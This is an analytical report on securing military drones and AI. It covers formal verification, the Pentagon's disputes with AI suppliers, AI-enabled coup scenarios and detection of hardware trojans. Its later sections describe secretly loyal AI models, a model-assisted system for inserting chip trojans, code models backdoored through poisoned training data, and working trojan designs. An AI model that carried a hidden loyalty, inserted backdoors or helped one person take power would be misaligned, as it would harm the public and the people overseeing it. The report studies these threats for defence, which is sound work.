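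These results are strong, especially since the attackers knew the design, but they have limits. The programme assumed that the hardware was sound. The attackers assessed only the parts that the researchers had re-engineered, and the helicopter's flight computer kept a commercial operating system with no proof of correctness, shielded by the mission computer. DARPA adds that the system "has yet to be successfully hacked", and that hackers at the DEF CON conference also failed against the quadcopter. That record is less impressive than the six-week tests, because no hostile state has had much reason to spend years attacking a research aircraft.

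### Separation and duplicates in a strike drone

In the drone that the soldier sent towards the road, a designer could put the radio, the vision model, flight control and the fuze into separate partitions, or on separate chips. The vision model's partition could send flight control only a steering direction. The fuze could stay unarmed until its own sensors showed that the drone had travelled a safe distance from the operator. A bad camera driver could then spoil the attack, but it couldn't set off the charge in the soldier's hands.

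However, separation protects less here than it did in HACMS. The Little Bird could fly without its camera program, but the strike drone needs its vision model to choose the target. If someone has trained that model to pick ambulances, it can still direct the drone at them, because the designer had to let it pass its choice of target to the rest of the system. A geofence would help by keeping the drone in the battle area, but it wouldn't protect any ambulances there.

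Duplicate parts from independent makers can catch some problems that separation does not stop. If two satellite receivers disagree, the drone can tell that at least one is wrong but not which, and with three it can follow the majority. This protection depends on the parts failing in different ways. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported in 1986 that 27 separately written versions of a program for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance. Hardware has a similar problem, since two brands of receiver may contain the same chip. A large aircraft can carry three of everything, but a cheap quadcopter can spare little weight or power, so duplication probably makes sense there for only a few parts.

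### DARPA's work since 2025

HACMS did not change how the Pentagon usually buys software, and DARPA has spent the past two years trying to get its tools into ordinary weapons programmes. DARPA and the armed services jointly fund the projects in its Resilient Software Systems Capstone, which last about 24 months each. In June 2025 the Air Force volunteered the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, for the first of four demonstrations. Engineers would run the tools on older versions of the drone's software to see whether they found flaws that conventional testing had missed. The Army, the Navy and a joint NASA and Space Force team were to follow.

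Since the Reaper was chosen for the project, the United States has lost dozens of them in the Iran campaign and now wants a cheaper successor sooner, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper* (2026). The project may still be useful. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* page describes a best-practice guide as one of the main products, and its lessons should apply to other aircraft.

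The Army has used related tools on the MRZR, a light off-road vehicle. *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025) reports that attackers who got into the vehicle's systems still could not make it do anything its operator hadn't approved. The project was part of a programme to repair firmware whose source code is no longer available, a common problem for buyers with old equipment. The article also cites a DARPA estimate that broad use of formal methods would remove 80 to 90% of the military's cyber vulnerabilities. It doesn't explain how the figure was derived, and DARPA developed many of the tools, so the estimate is best read as a hope.

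A Senate committee has told the Pentagon to write a strategy for moving these tools into production. *Provable Security* (Shull, 2026), a presentation by the Pentagon official in charge of advanced computing and software, sets out a draft with five levels. At the first level, a contractor would deliver an automatically extracted description of the system's architecture. The next three levels add, in order, a description of every valid input at each interface, a certificate of memory safety, and proofs of chosen properties. Only the top level requires full specifications, with proofs of security against defined threats. A buyer could write any of these requirements into a contract more easily than a general demand for secure software.

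### What the proofs leave out

A proof establishes only that a system meets its specification, which can omit something important. The HACMS team decided that a military drone must obey any command from an authorised user, even an order to crash. Cofer and colleagues accept that if an attacker takes over such a user's identity, "no straightforward mitigation is possible". A supplier that keeps valid credentials after delivery could therefore misuse a drone that meets its specification. Correct parts may also combine badly, as Anjana Rajan of the company Atalanta argued in a seL4 Summit keynote (2026).

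Vision models are harder to verify because nobody knows how to define mathematically what a truck looks like. Engineers can prove that the program running the model is memory-safe, but not that the model will recognise an ambulance. Mills and colleagues concede that formal methods are "not a silver bullet" here and that DARPA is still looking for ways to secure AI components.

All the HACMS results would fail if the processor contained a hardware trojan that ignored seL4's partitions, and Thompson warned that a backdoor at that level would be almost impossible to detect. Defenders reply that engineers can apply formal methods to chip designs too. Researchers at UNSW Sydney are extracting verified specifications from the design files of an open-source chip, because manufacturers' datasheets are often wrong. But a proof about a design doesn't show that the factory built that design, so the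 buyer also needs physical inspection, a trusted factory or a second chip from elsewhere.

None of this refutes the view, since hardly anyone claims that checking or containing every part guarantees total safety. Fisher told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a skilled and well-funded adversary "can probably still break in". She compared current practice to leaving a house's doors and windows open when locks are already available.

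### The cost of updates

Few weapons use these methods, probably mainly because they take so much work. seL4 took more than five times as long to prove as to write, and the work continues after delivery. Defense and Munitions' *BAE Systems* explains that engineers using current tools have to rewrite proofs whenever the code or the specification changes, which "fails to scale". An army at war may want to change its drones' software every few weeks to cope with new jamming.

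Separating the verified code from the rest partly solves this problem. If only the kernel, the message checks and the geofence are formally verified, programmers can update the camera software as often as they like without changing the verified parts. Collins Aerospace (2025), an American avionics company, tried something similar for DARPA. It ran its existing mission software for groups of drones, unmodified, inside a partition on seL4, and the software completed a simulated surveillance mission. Countermeasures to jamming are harder to handle this way because they may require changes to the radio and navigation code that a designer would most want to verify.

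DARPA's deputy director, Rob McHenry, argues that proof can also save money, because programmers spend much of their time looking for bugs that a proof would have ruled out. He cites Amazon's cloud business, which uses formal methods at scale. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because Amazon controls its own software and machines, while a prime contractor has to integrate code from many suppliers.

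AI may reduce the work of checking every part. Tahat, Hardin and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, had a language model turn 37 pages of English requirements for an infant incubator into more than 40 formal contracts, then repair the code until checking tools accepted it. Without the team's reusable rules, the same kind of model had worked for over half an hour without finishing a single block. With the rules, repairing and verifying the application code took less than 20 minutes. The buyer doesn't have to trust the AI's proofs, because a separate tool checks them. But that tool checks the code against contracts the AI also wrote, so a person who understands the device, whether an incubator or a fuze, still has to confirm that the contracts match the English requirements.

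If proofs become easy to produce, the remaining obstacle may be a lack of demand. The organisers of a panel at the seL4 Summit described a deadlock in which regulators won't require an immature technology, and companies won't invest in maturing it until a rule creates a market. EU rules may ease this a little, because the drafters of a standard for operating systems under the Cyber Resilience Act have accepted formal verification as one way to meet its security requirements. The act exempts products made only for defence, but it could still apply to civilian parts in a small drone.

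## Two views on who should control a military AI system after delivery

A supplier that has passed every test of origin and correctness can still limit how its customer uses the product. It can list forbidden uses in a usage policy that forms part of the contract, or train a language model to refuse certain requests, so that the limit applies whether or not the user has read the contract. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 centred on such limits. Both sides said they wanted American forces to have strong AI, but they disagreed about who decides how those forces may use it.

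### The case for full control by the armed force

Defense Secretary Hegseth made full control official policy in the Department of War's AI strategy (2026), a memorandum of 9 January. He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. Such a clause lets the armed force use a model for anything the law allows, with no further limits from the supplier's own policy. Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must have models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He also argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't quite do what people intend.

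Supporters of military control base their case on who is accountable for a war, since officers answer to elected politicians and a company's chief executive answers to shareholders. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, who concluded that the military's rules and policies can't be left to a single company. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that a company can't expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". On this view, a maker of AI models should have no more say over a mission than a maker of fighter jets.

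Supporters also worry about uncertainty, because a planner who doesn't know whether the model will answer tomorrow has to keep a slower method ready. Thayer argues that a supplier's power to withhold, alter or attach conditions to a critical technology can create operational risk even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage. Government lawyers said in a July hearing that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. A buyer who can't tell by inspecting a model what it will refuse has more reason to want that settled in the contract.

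The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Silicon Valley can't own the Pentagon's kill switch* argues that the government needs both contractual and technical authority over any AI that a mission depends on. In this view, the government should be able to stop the system, freeze an approved version, go back to an earlier one, and keep essential operations running if its relationship with the supplier fails. A contract that permits "any lawful use" doesn't by itself provide any of these powers, because permission to use a model doesn't keep it available or unchanged.

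Freezing a version is also hard to reconcile with another of Hegseth's orders, that the newest models should reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. If the armed forces change models that often, they will have little time to test a version before freezing it.

### A design for replaceable models

Hegseth's memorandum tells programme managers to insist on modular designs, so that outsiders can replace a component without the prime contractor's help. Wei and Shu (2026) describe what this could mean for commercial AI models in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*. They want the state to keep control of six things even when a company supplies the model: which outputs may inform which actions, which model handles which task, when versions change, what the system refuses, what records it keeps, and who gives final approval.

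Suppliers can weaken that control without meaning harm. They can build refusals into a model, change its behaviour in an update, or gain bargaining power because they could withdraw it. The customer may not be able to find out why a model suppressed an answer. Wei and Shu also expect military staff to adapt to a dominant model until their habits follow the supplier's rules.

Their remedy is to put state-owned software between the model and anyone who acts on its answers. For example, an intelligence officer's request for a list of likely fuel depots in a region would go through seven steps.

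1. The request and the data enter through a controlled interface, which labels the data with its source.
2. One or more commercial models analyse the data and return a list in a standard format. They cannot issue commands.
3. The state's software considers how confident the models are, what the list is for and which restrictions apply. It can turn to another model if one is unavailable.
4. Further checks, based on rules that the armed force wrote, determine whether the list may go forward.
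5. Human reviewers examine it at points fixed in advance.
6. Someone with the proper authority decides whether to act on it.
7. Logs preserve the model's version, the prompts, the rules that applied, any human intervention and the outcome. Investigators can then reconstruct the decision, and engineers can return to an earlier version.

Because every model's output arrives in the same format, the army can change suppliers without rebuilding the rest of the system. Wei and Shu also want a reduced mode of operation when no suitable model is available. They propose that buyers ask whether the mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws its service or fails certification.

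Wei and Shu's design is conceptual; they report no experiments and keep its methods a trade secret. The design looks sensible for a planning staff, but a standard format doesn't make two models equally good at finding depots, and the army would have to test each replacement again. The Pentagon's experience suggests that replacing a model takes months. It broke with Anthropic around the beginning of March 2026. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) described a fast-tracked migration that was still unfinished in September. In late October, Toh and Mullins thought it unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement.

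The design would not suit the drone on the road to the front, because Wei and Shu require human approval before a model's output can lead to an attack, and the drone has lost its radio link by the time it would need that approval. Full control of an autonomous weapon would have to be simpler. The army would hold its own copy of the vision model and decide before launch which version the drone uses.

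### The case for limits set by the supplier

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive conceded that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions (Amodei, 2026). He said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he refused to agree to fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, for quite different reasons.

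His objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. He thought they "may prove critical for our national defense", but he did not think the most advanced AI models were dependable enough to run them yet. He also argued that such weapons would lack the judgment of trained troops and that the guardrails they needed did not exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but by his account the Pentagon had not accepted. His objection is a manufacturer's warning about the limits of its product. It would no longer apply if the models became good enough, and the Pentagon could in principle check it by testing them.

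On surveillance, Amodei worried instead that AI would do the job well. American agencies can already buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless, but AI can automatically combine them into a picture of anyone's life, for a whole population. Amodei argued that, to the extent this is legal, the law has not caught up with the technology. If he is right, a promise to stay within the law gives Americans little protection from such surveillance. This argument is his most direct answer to "any lawful use", but also the easiest to attack, because it relies on a company to enforce a limit that Congress has not set.

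Amodei promised a smooth handover if the Pentagon chose another supplier, and said Anthropic would keep its models available on its proposed terms for as long as necessary. This partly addresses the worry about sudden withdrawal, but people who want full control would still prefer a technical guarantee to a promise.

### Obedient machines and the risk of a coup

The argument for outside limits gets broader once machines start to replace soldiers. Even dictators need other people to carry out their orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been "a crucial check on power", and that an army of machines that obeyed one person would remove that check.

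In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains why this would be a large change for the United States. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, so a president who wanted their help with a coup would probably not get it. Nobody has yet settled what military robots would be loyal to. Davidson thinks it might be completely legal under current law to program them to follow the commander-in-chief, in which case "any lawful use" would permit the arrangement he fears. He suggests that a tenth of the machines could be enough for a coup if the others were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

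Forethought wants developers to train AI systems to follow the law and to write such rules into their contracts with governments. It favours contracts partly because a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. It also recommends that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials, or need the approval of several senior ones, perhaps with a judge able to block them. Forethought also wants armed forces to develop their systems with AI from several independent companies.

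The advice about several companies reflects a fear of the suppliers themselves. Forethought considers executives of leading AI companies the people most likely to create a secret loyalty. This is a hidden disposition in a model to advance a particular person's interests. In one of its invented scenarios, the head of a national AI project worries that Pentagon officials will weaponise his technology, so he makes all future systems secretly loyal to himself. His combat robots eventually surround the White House. In another, a head of state presses for military robots that obey him, and the developers never decide whether the robots should put his orders or the law first.

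Forethought's example of obedient robots supports limits that the state cannot remove, while its example of robots around the White House supports keeping suppliers from controlling weapons they have sold. Anthropic's supporters can therefore cite the first against the Pentagon, and Thayer could cite the second against Anthropic. Forethought itself asks for closer supervision of AI companies as well as limits on governments.

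These scenarios assume AI that surpasses top human experts at things like strategy and hacking, and the most dramatic ones assume robots that can fully replace soldiers. A quadcopter that picks out trucks is far less capable. Forethought argues for acting early because the capabilities could arrive quickly, while good rules will be slow to write. It concedes that it isn't clear what an AI system should do when rival authorities disagree about what is legal. This is a serious problem, since a coup is likely to produce that kind of disagreement.

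### Vetoes, refusals and replacements

A supplier's veto is less alarming if the customer can leave. Rita Lin, the federal judge in one of Anthropic's cases, wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to The Daily Beast. One reply is that a migration lasting more than half a year is too slow for a war. Much of the dispute seems to depend on how quickly the military can switch. A supplier's refusal works as a veto only while no one else can do the job, so a force that built something like Wei and Shu's design would have less to fear from Anthropic's terms.

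A government that can switch suppliers would also have less reason to respect one company's rules. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Forethought's recommendations conflict here. Having several independent suppliers gives some protection against one company's secret loyalty, but it also lets a government that dislikes one company's rules buy from a competitor that has none. To prevent that, the rules would have to be in every supplier's contract or in legislation.

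The argument from accountability has a weak point too, because voters can't judge contract terms they aren't allowed to read. In July, Senator Warren (2026) complained in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails". Military use of AI had already expanded by then, including in the war with Iran.

Suppliers may know little about how the customer uses their models. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that when a Bloomberg journalist asked Amodei whether the American strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren had involved his company's tools, he said he didn't know. If a supplier can't monitor compliance with its usage policy, the policy depends heavily on the customer's good faith.

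A model's refusal is also not a close substitute for a soldier's. Thousands of soldiers decide separately whether to obey an order, and a plotter has to worry about each of them. Copies of a model have the same training, and a small group at one company chose what they should refuse. If that group made a mistake, or an executive overruled it, every copy would be affected.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, doubts that AI companies should be judging these risks at all. The Intercept obtained contract terms under which four companies forecast the dangers of their own products for the Pentagon. Khlaaf called this a conflict of interest and wants independent assessment instead. Her objection would also apply to Amodei's claim about reliability, though a company that talks down its own product has less obvious reason to mislead. An independent tester could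 determine whether a model is fit for a weapon, but not whether the government should be free to watch its citizens, which is a political question.

### What rival suppliers agreed to

OpenAI has published passages from its contract, while most of what outsiders know about Google's comes from a report in The Information. Reuters could not verify that report, according to The Jerusalem Post. But Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) confirmed through a source that Google had agreed to "all lawful use".

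| Supplier | Permitted use | Stated limits | Control of the model's safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, position of February 2026 | All but two uses | No mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons | Anthropic keeps safeguards against both uses |
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | No intentional domestic surveillance; no independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI claims "full discretion" |
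| Google, as reported | "Any lawful government purpose" | Not for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control" | Google adjusts them at the government's request |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | "Lawful operational use" | None made public | Not public |

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) announces red lines much like Anthropic's, but the contract language is looser. The contract bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every attack, so this clause may forbid very little.

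The surveillance terms are stronger. An amendment of 2 March rules out deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased personal data, which was Amodei's example. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services. The word "deliberate" still leaves room to argue about incidental surveillance.

OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies of early 2026 even if the government later relaxes them. In the published passages, however, only Directive 3000.09 carries a version date, and the sentence that cites it concerns testing. The clause on human control refers only to "Department policy". A court might read that as the policy in force at the time, in which case the clause's requirements could change when the Pentagon updates the directive.

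OpenAI relies more on technical arrangements. It runs the models only in the cloud, behind its own safety filters, and keeps security-cleared staff involved. It could also end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. However, according to Transformer, a source warned The Verge that the filters could not confirm whether a person had reviewed a target before a strike. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the company does not "get to make operational decisions".

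The Pentagon seems to have wanted fewer refusals from the model itself. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document that asked for a special version with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft and that the Pentagon removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it. A government lawyer told The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Even if OpenAI is right, the draft is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted. A request for fewer refusals can have an innocent motive, since models sometimes refuse harmless tasks that resemble forbidden ones, but the same change could also weaken a limit that the contract still contains.

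Other papers The Intercept obtained show OpenAI agreeing to place its engineers with military commands, including in "warfighting support settings". They also contain a "System Oversight" section, which the government fully redacted. The Intercept found no such section in its documents from Google and xAI, but this proves little because it was still waiting for those companies' agreements on classified networks.

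Google's reported terms come closest to what Hegseth asked for. Tom's Hardware quotes a clause that denies Google any right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making", alongside the language about human oversight. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised the agreement as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". If the reports are accurate, he appears to be right that the limits depend on whether the Pentagon is willing to observe them.

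By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks, listed in the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*. It wanted several suppliers to avoid depending on one, as Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) notes. But some of the eight, such as Oracle, mainly supply computing rather than their own models, so the Pentagon has fewer than eight independent sources of models.

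A supplier that has given up its veto can still turn down work. Tom's Hardware reports that Google pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. This is consistent with Thayer's argument, because Google declined the work before any armed force depended on it.

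## Can hidden functions in chips and software be found before use?

The choice between banning Chinese flight controllers and checking every controller depends on how much an inspection can find. If inspectors could reliably find hidden functions, buyers would have less reason to care who made a part. Otherwise, even a drone whose software has been formally proven correct could misbehave because someone altered its chip. Most of the evidence about chips comes from trojans that researchers built themselves, because nobody appears to have publicly documented one that an enemy hid in the silicon of a mass-produced chip. There are real cases of hidden functions in software and finished devices.

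### A trigger and an effect

A hardware trojan usually has a trigger, the rare input that activates it, and an effect, the harm it then does. For example, a trojan in a strike drone's satellite-navigation receiver might activate only in a certain region after a certain date, then report a position 300 metres off. An engineer who tested the receiver outside that region or before that date would see it work correctly.

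Chip makers test their products for manufacturing faults by feeding in signals and comparing the output with the right answers. A fault such as a broken connection usually spoils many answers, but the designer of a trojan can choose a trigger that the tests are very unlikely to include. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, a tester who tried a billion numbers a second would need nearly 600 years to try them all. Testing a processor is harder still, because its behaviour also depends on what it has stored from earlier inputs. *Designing and implementing malicious hardware* (King, Tucek and colleagues, 2008) calculates that even a modest processor has at least 2 to the power of 655,872 possible states.

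Inspectors can also measure a chip's power use, heat or timing and compare the results with those of a chip they know to be clean, if they have one. Or they can take the chip apart and look at it under a microscope. According to *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016), an elaborate trigger hides a trojan better from testers but needs more circuitry, which makes the trojan easier to see or measure.

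### Trojans that researchers built

King and colleagues at the University of Illinois showed that a powerful trojan needs little circuitry. They added 1,341 logic gates to an open-source processor design that had about 1.79 million, an increase of 0.08%, and ran the altered design on a reprogrammable chip with a full Linux system. When the machine received a certain network message, which Linux discarded as junk, the added circuit loaded hidden instructions from it. Anyone could then log in to any account, including the administrator's, by typing the password "letmein", after which the hidden instructions removed themselves.

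Stealing a file through this backdoor slowed the machine by only about 0.02% more than logging in with the real password and stealing the same file. Leaving the backdoor active all the time slowed it by 13%, which a user might notice. A smaller version, with 959 extra gates, let an ordinary program read and change any part of the memory, which would defeat seL4's partitions.

The Illinois trojan was in the design, so a reviewer might have spotted the 117 extra lines of code that described it. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) shows how an attacker in the factory could insert a trojan without adding gates or wires. Factories add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts. Changing the dopants in a few transistors can hold their output permanently at 0 or 1 without changing the visible layout.

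The team applied this idea to the published design of the random-number generator in some Intel processors. Encryption keys depend on such numbers being unpredictable, but the altered generator's output depended on only 32 random bits. That leaves about 4.3 billion possibilities, few enough for a computer to try them all. The output still passed a standard set of American randomness tests, and it passed the generator's own self-test because the wrong output produced the right checksum. A drone with keys this weak might accept a stranger's commands, and flight tests would not reveal the problem.

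Yang and colleagues, at the University of Michigan, went further and had a malicious processor manufactured. They added a single gate in an empty space of a finished layout. The gate contained a capacitor, which stored a little electric charge each time a chosen wire switched between 0 and 1. Ordinary programs rarely switch that wire, so the charge leaked away. A program written to trigger the gate switched the wire fast enough to fill the capacitor, which gave that program full control of the processor. A varied set of ordinary test programs never triggered it. The design largely avoids the trade-off the team describes between making a trigger rare and keeping its circuitry small.

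These experiments show what a well-informed attacker could do, but they probably understate the difficulty. Becker and colleagues think the main obstacles in practice are working out how someone else's chip is laid out and learning which tests it will face. Designers can also harden a chip's layout against trojans before manufacture. In a contest described in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025), four teams totalling 23 designers did this while three specialists kept trying to insert trojans.

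### The Actel chip

The best-known finding in a real military-grade chip was more ambiguous than a trojan. *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (Skorobogatov and Woods, 2012) examined the ProASIC3, a customer-programmable chip widely used by armed forces and industry. Its maker, the American company Actel, had by then become part of Microsemi. According to the chip's documentation, nobody could read a customer's program back out of it.

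The researchers sent undocumented commands to the chip's test port and measured tiny changes in its power use as it responded. They found a function, protected by a secret key, that let someone read the program, and they extracted the key. *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (Schneier, 2012) reproduces a later reply in which they said the key was the same in every chip of four product families. An enemy who recovered an unexploded missile containing one of these chips could therefore copy the guidance program from it. No update can remove the function, because it is part of the silicon.

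Microsemi at first said that it had "not been able to confirm or deny" the finding, according to Scientific American's *A Hacker-Ready Chip*. On 31 May 2012 it denied that there was any "designed feature that would enable the circumvention of the user security", according to Evertiq's *Microsemi refutes researcher claims* (2012). In a fuller reply, Microsemi said that the key gave access to a factory test facility that was disabled in every chip it shipped and could be opened only with the customer's own passcode. The researchers answered that customers got this protection only if they set a special fuse that Microsemi had not told them about, and that the passcode could also be extracted.

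The function was probably a convenience for engineers. In *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Skorobogatov writes that Microsemi later reviewed the findings with him and confirmed that the function was the factory test interface. Another researcher, quoted by Schneier, argued that makers often leave debugging functions in their products and that a factory could hardly have added something so complex on its own. Many news stories still blamed China. The researchers had encouraged this by writing in an early text that the chip was "manufactured in China", although Skorobogatov says they never claimed that anyone there had inserted the backdoor.

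An army that owns such chips is vulnerable whatever the motive for the hidden function was. But the case doesn't support excluding suppliers by country, since an American company designed the function. It also suggests that ordinary inspection is weak, because military customers had been buying the chip for years before two researchers found the function with a new measuring technique.

### Comparing a chip with its design

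The most encouraging evidence for inspection comes from a 2023 experiment in Germany and Belgium, described in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tried to find small changes in four real chips by photographing the chips from the back with an electron microscope and comparing the images with the design files. One team chose the changes, and another had to find them without knowing what or where they were. Chips consist largely of standard cells, small blocks that each perform one logical operation, and every change added a cell or replaced one with another.

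Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) explains that the team could not alter chips that had already been made, so it changed the design files afterwards to create mismatches. An algorithm then looked for them. The chip sizes in the table are manufacturing generations in nanometres, with smaller numbers meaning finer and more densely packed circuits.

| Chip size | Cells examined | Changes found | False alarms | Time to photograph |
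|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | About 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | About 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | About 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | About 36 hours |

The algorithm found 37 of 40 changes among 3.4 million cells, which is impressive. It raised about 14 false alarms for each real change, many because of dust, but a person can check a few hundred suspicious cells by eye. All three changes it missed were replacements in the 28-nanometre chip, where the pictures were poorer and the cells looked more alike.

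Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, re-examined the same pictures to find out which of those two problems mattered more. They compared the positions of the vias, small vertical connections that appear as bright dots, and averaged many examples of each cell to remove noise. Their method found all 40 changes. It also revealed pairs of cells that look the same but do opposite things, a problem that a better microscope alone would not solve. In one pair, one cell passes a signal on unchanged and the other reverses it. The 28-nanometre chip had five pairs with identical dot patterns, the 90- and 40-nanometre chips had one each, and the 65-nanometre chip had only near matches.

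To show what an attacker could do with such pairs, the team designed a backdoored version of an open-source processor. Swapping two cells in a 28-nanometre layout, or three in a 65-nanometre one, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. The team did not manufacture it, and this crude version had no trigger, so a test that tried a forbidden operation would have exposed it. A stealthier version would need many more swaps. As a remedy, the designers barred the nine cell types in the five pairs from the 28-nanometre chip, which increased its area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the barred cells, but it would no longer look like a legitimate part of the design.

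Both studies depend on a design file that the inspector can trust, because the algorithm only detects differences between the file and the chip. If a dishonest employee added the trojan to the design, or it arrived in a bought-in block of circuitry, the chip will match its file and the inspection will find nothing. Such an inspection would have passed the Illinois processor, and also the Actel chip if, as seems likely, its test function was in the design from the start.

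Buyers of small drones face a more basic difficulty. Chip companies treat design files as trade secrets, so an army that buys computing modules from a shop will never see them. Those modules also use finer circuits than any the studies examined. The main chip in a Raspberry Pi 5 is made on a 16-nanometre process, and the one in Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a popular module for robots, on an 8-nanometre process. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to become harder to tell apart as they shrink, though they had only one 28-nanometre chip to judge from.

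### AI on both sides

Since a design file may contain a trojan, several recent studies use AI to search the code from which engineers generate chip designs. *TrojanLoC* (2025) describes language models trained on more than 17,000 designs with four main kinds of trojan. On a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, the system scored 0.99 out of 1 for detecting trojans in blocks of code and 0.92 for identifying the lines that contained them. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026) reports that trojans written into design code leave stable patterns after software has turned the code into a network of gates, which could help a buyer who receives only the gates.

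AI also makes trojans easier to write. In *CITADEL*, Thangellamudi, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model helps the user pick a weak point in a chip design and then inserts a trojan there. Every trojan it produced was valid code and worked when triggered, and large-scale random simulation exposed none of them. But random simulation is a weak test for trojans, for the same reason that factory tests are, and we can't tell from this result whether a detector like TrojanLoC would have caught them.

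If a chip's designers let an AI model write the code, an attacker may not need access to the designers. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) studies models trained to insert a trojan whenever a request contains a certain trigger. Its defence worked on models of very different sizes and when 1% to 10% of the training data was poisoned. It does not yet address triggers hidden in the part of the request that describes what the chip should do, which an engineer can't leave out.

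The evidence is more advanced for ordinary software. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, automated systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used programs, along with 18 real flaws that were already there. The average cost was about $152 per task, and AI models have improved a good deal since. But the planted flaws imitated programmers' mistakes, whereas someone writing a backdoor can run the same tools first and revise the code until they detect nothing.

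Defenders have one lasting advantage, which is that the buyer can keep the design or code and rescan it as detection tools improve, while the attacker has to finish the trojan before delivery. A backdoor that detectors miss in 2026 might be found in 2028, when the drone could still be in a warehouse.

### Tampering that reached its users

In the documented cases, attackers mostly used simpler methods than altering a chip. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded at almost the same time. The blasts killed at least 12 people, including two children, and wounded about 2,800. Israel had supplied the pagers through front companies and hidden a thin layer of explosive inside the battery packs. Reuters reported that Hezbollah had put the pagers through airport-style scanners when they arrived and found nothing suspicious. Users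 later noticed that the batteries ran down too quickly, but Hezbollah was still handing out pagers hours before the attack.

In February 2025, Russian bloggers and state media reported that video goggles for drone pilots had exploded when soldiers switched them on. Someone had put explosives inside commercial goggles and donated them to the troops as aid. One soldier reportedly noticed that the packaging had already been opened. The accounts come mostly from Russian sources, and the number of injured is uncertain. As far as is known, the units had no routine for opening and inspecting donated equipment before use.

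Software inspection failed more subtly with XZ Utils, a compression tool in which a trusted maintainer planted a backdoor. The maintainer disguised most of the malicious code as damaged files for testing the tool. The step that activated the code was only in the packages prepared for release, so reviewers reading the public repository could not see that step. The backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many Linux computers through the program that administrators use to log in remotely. Andres Freund, the Microsoft engineer who caught it, had noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first infected release and before the most widely used stable versions of Linux had adopted the infected code.

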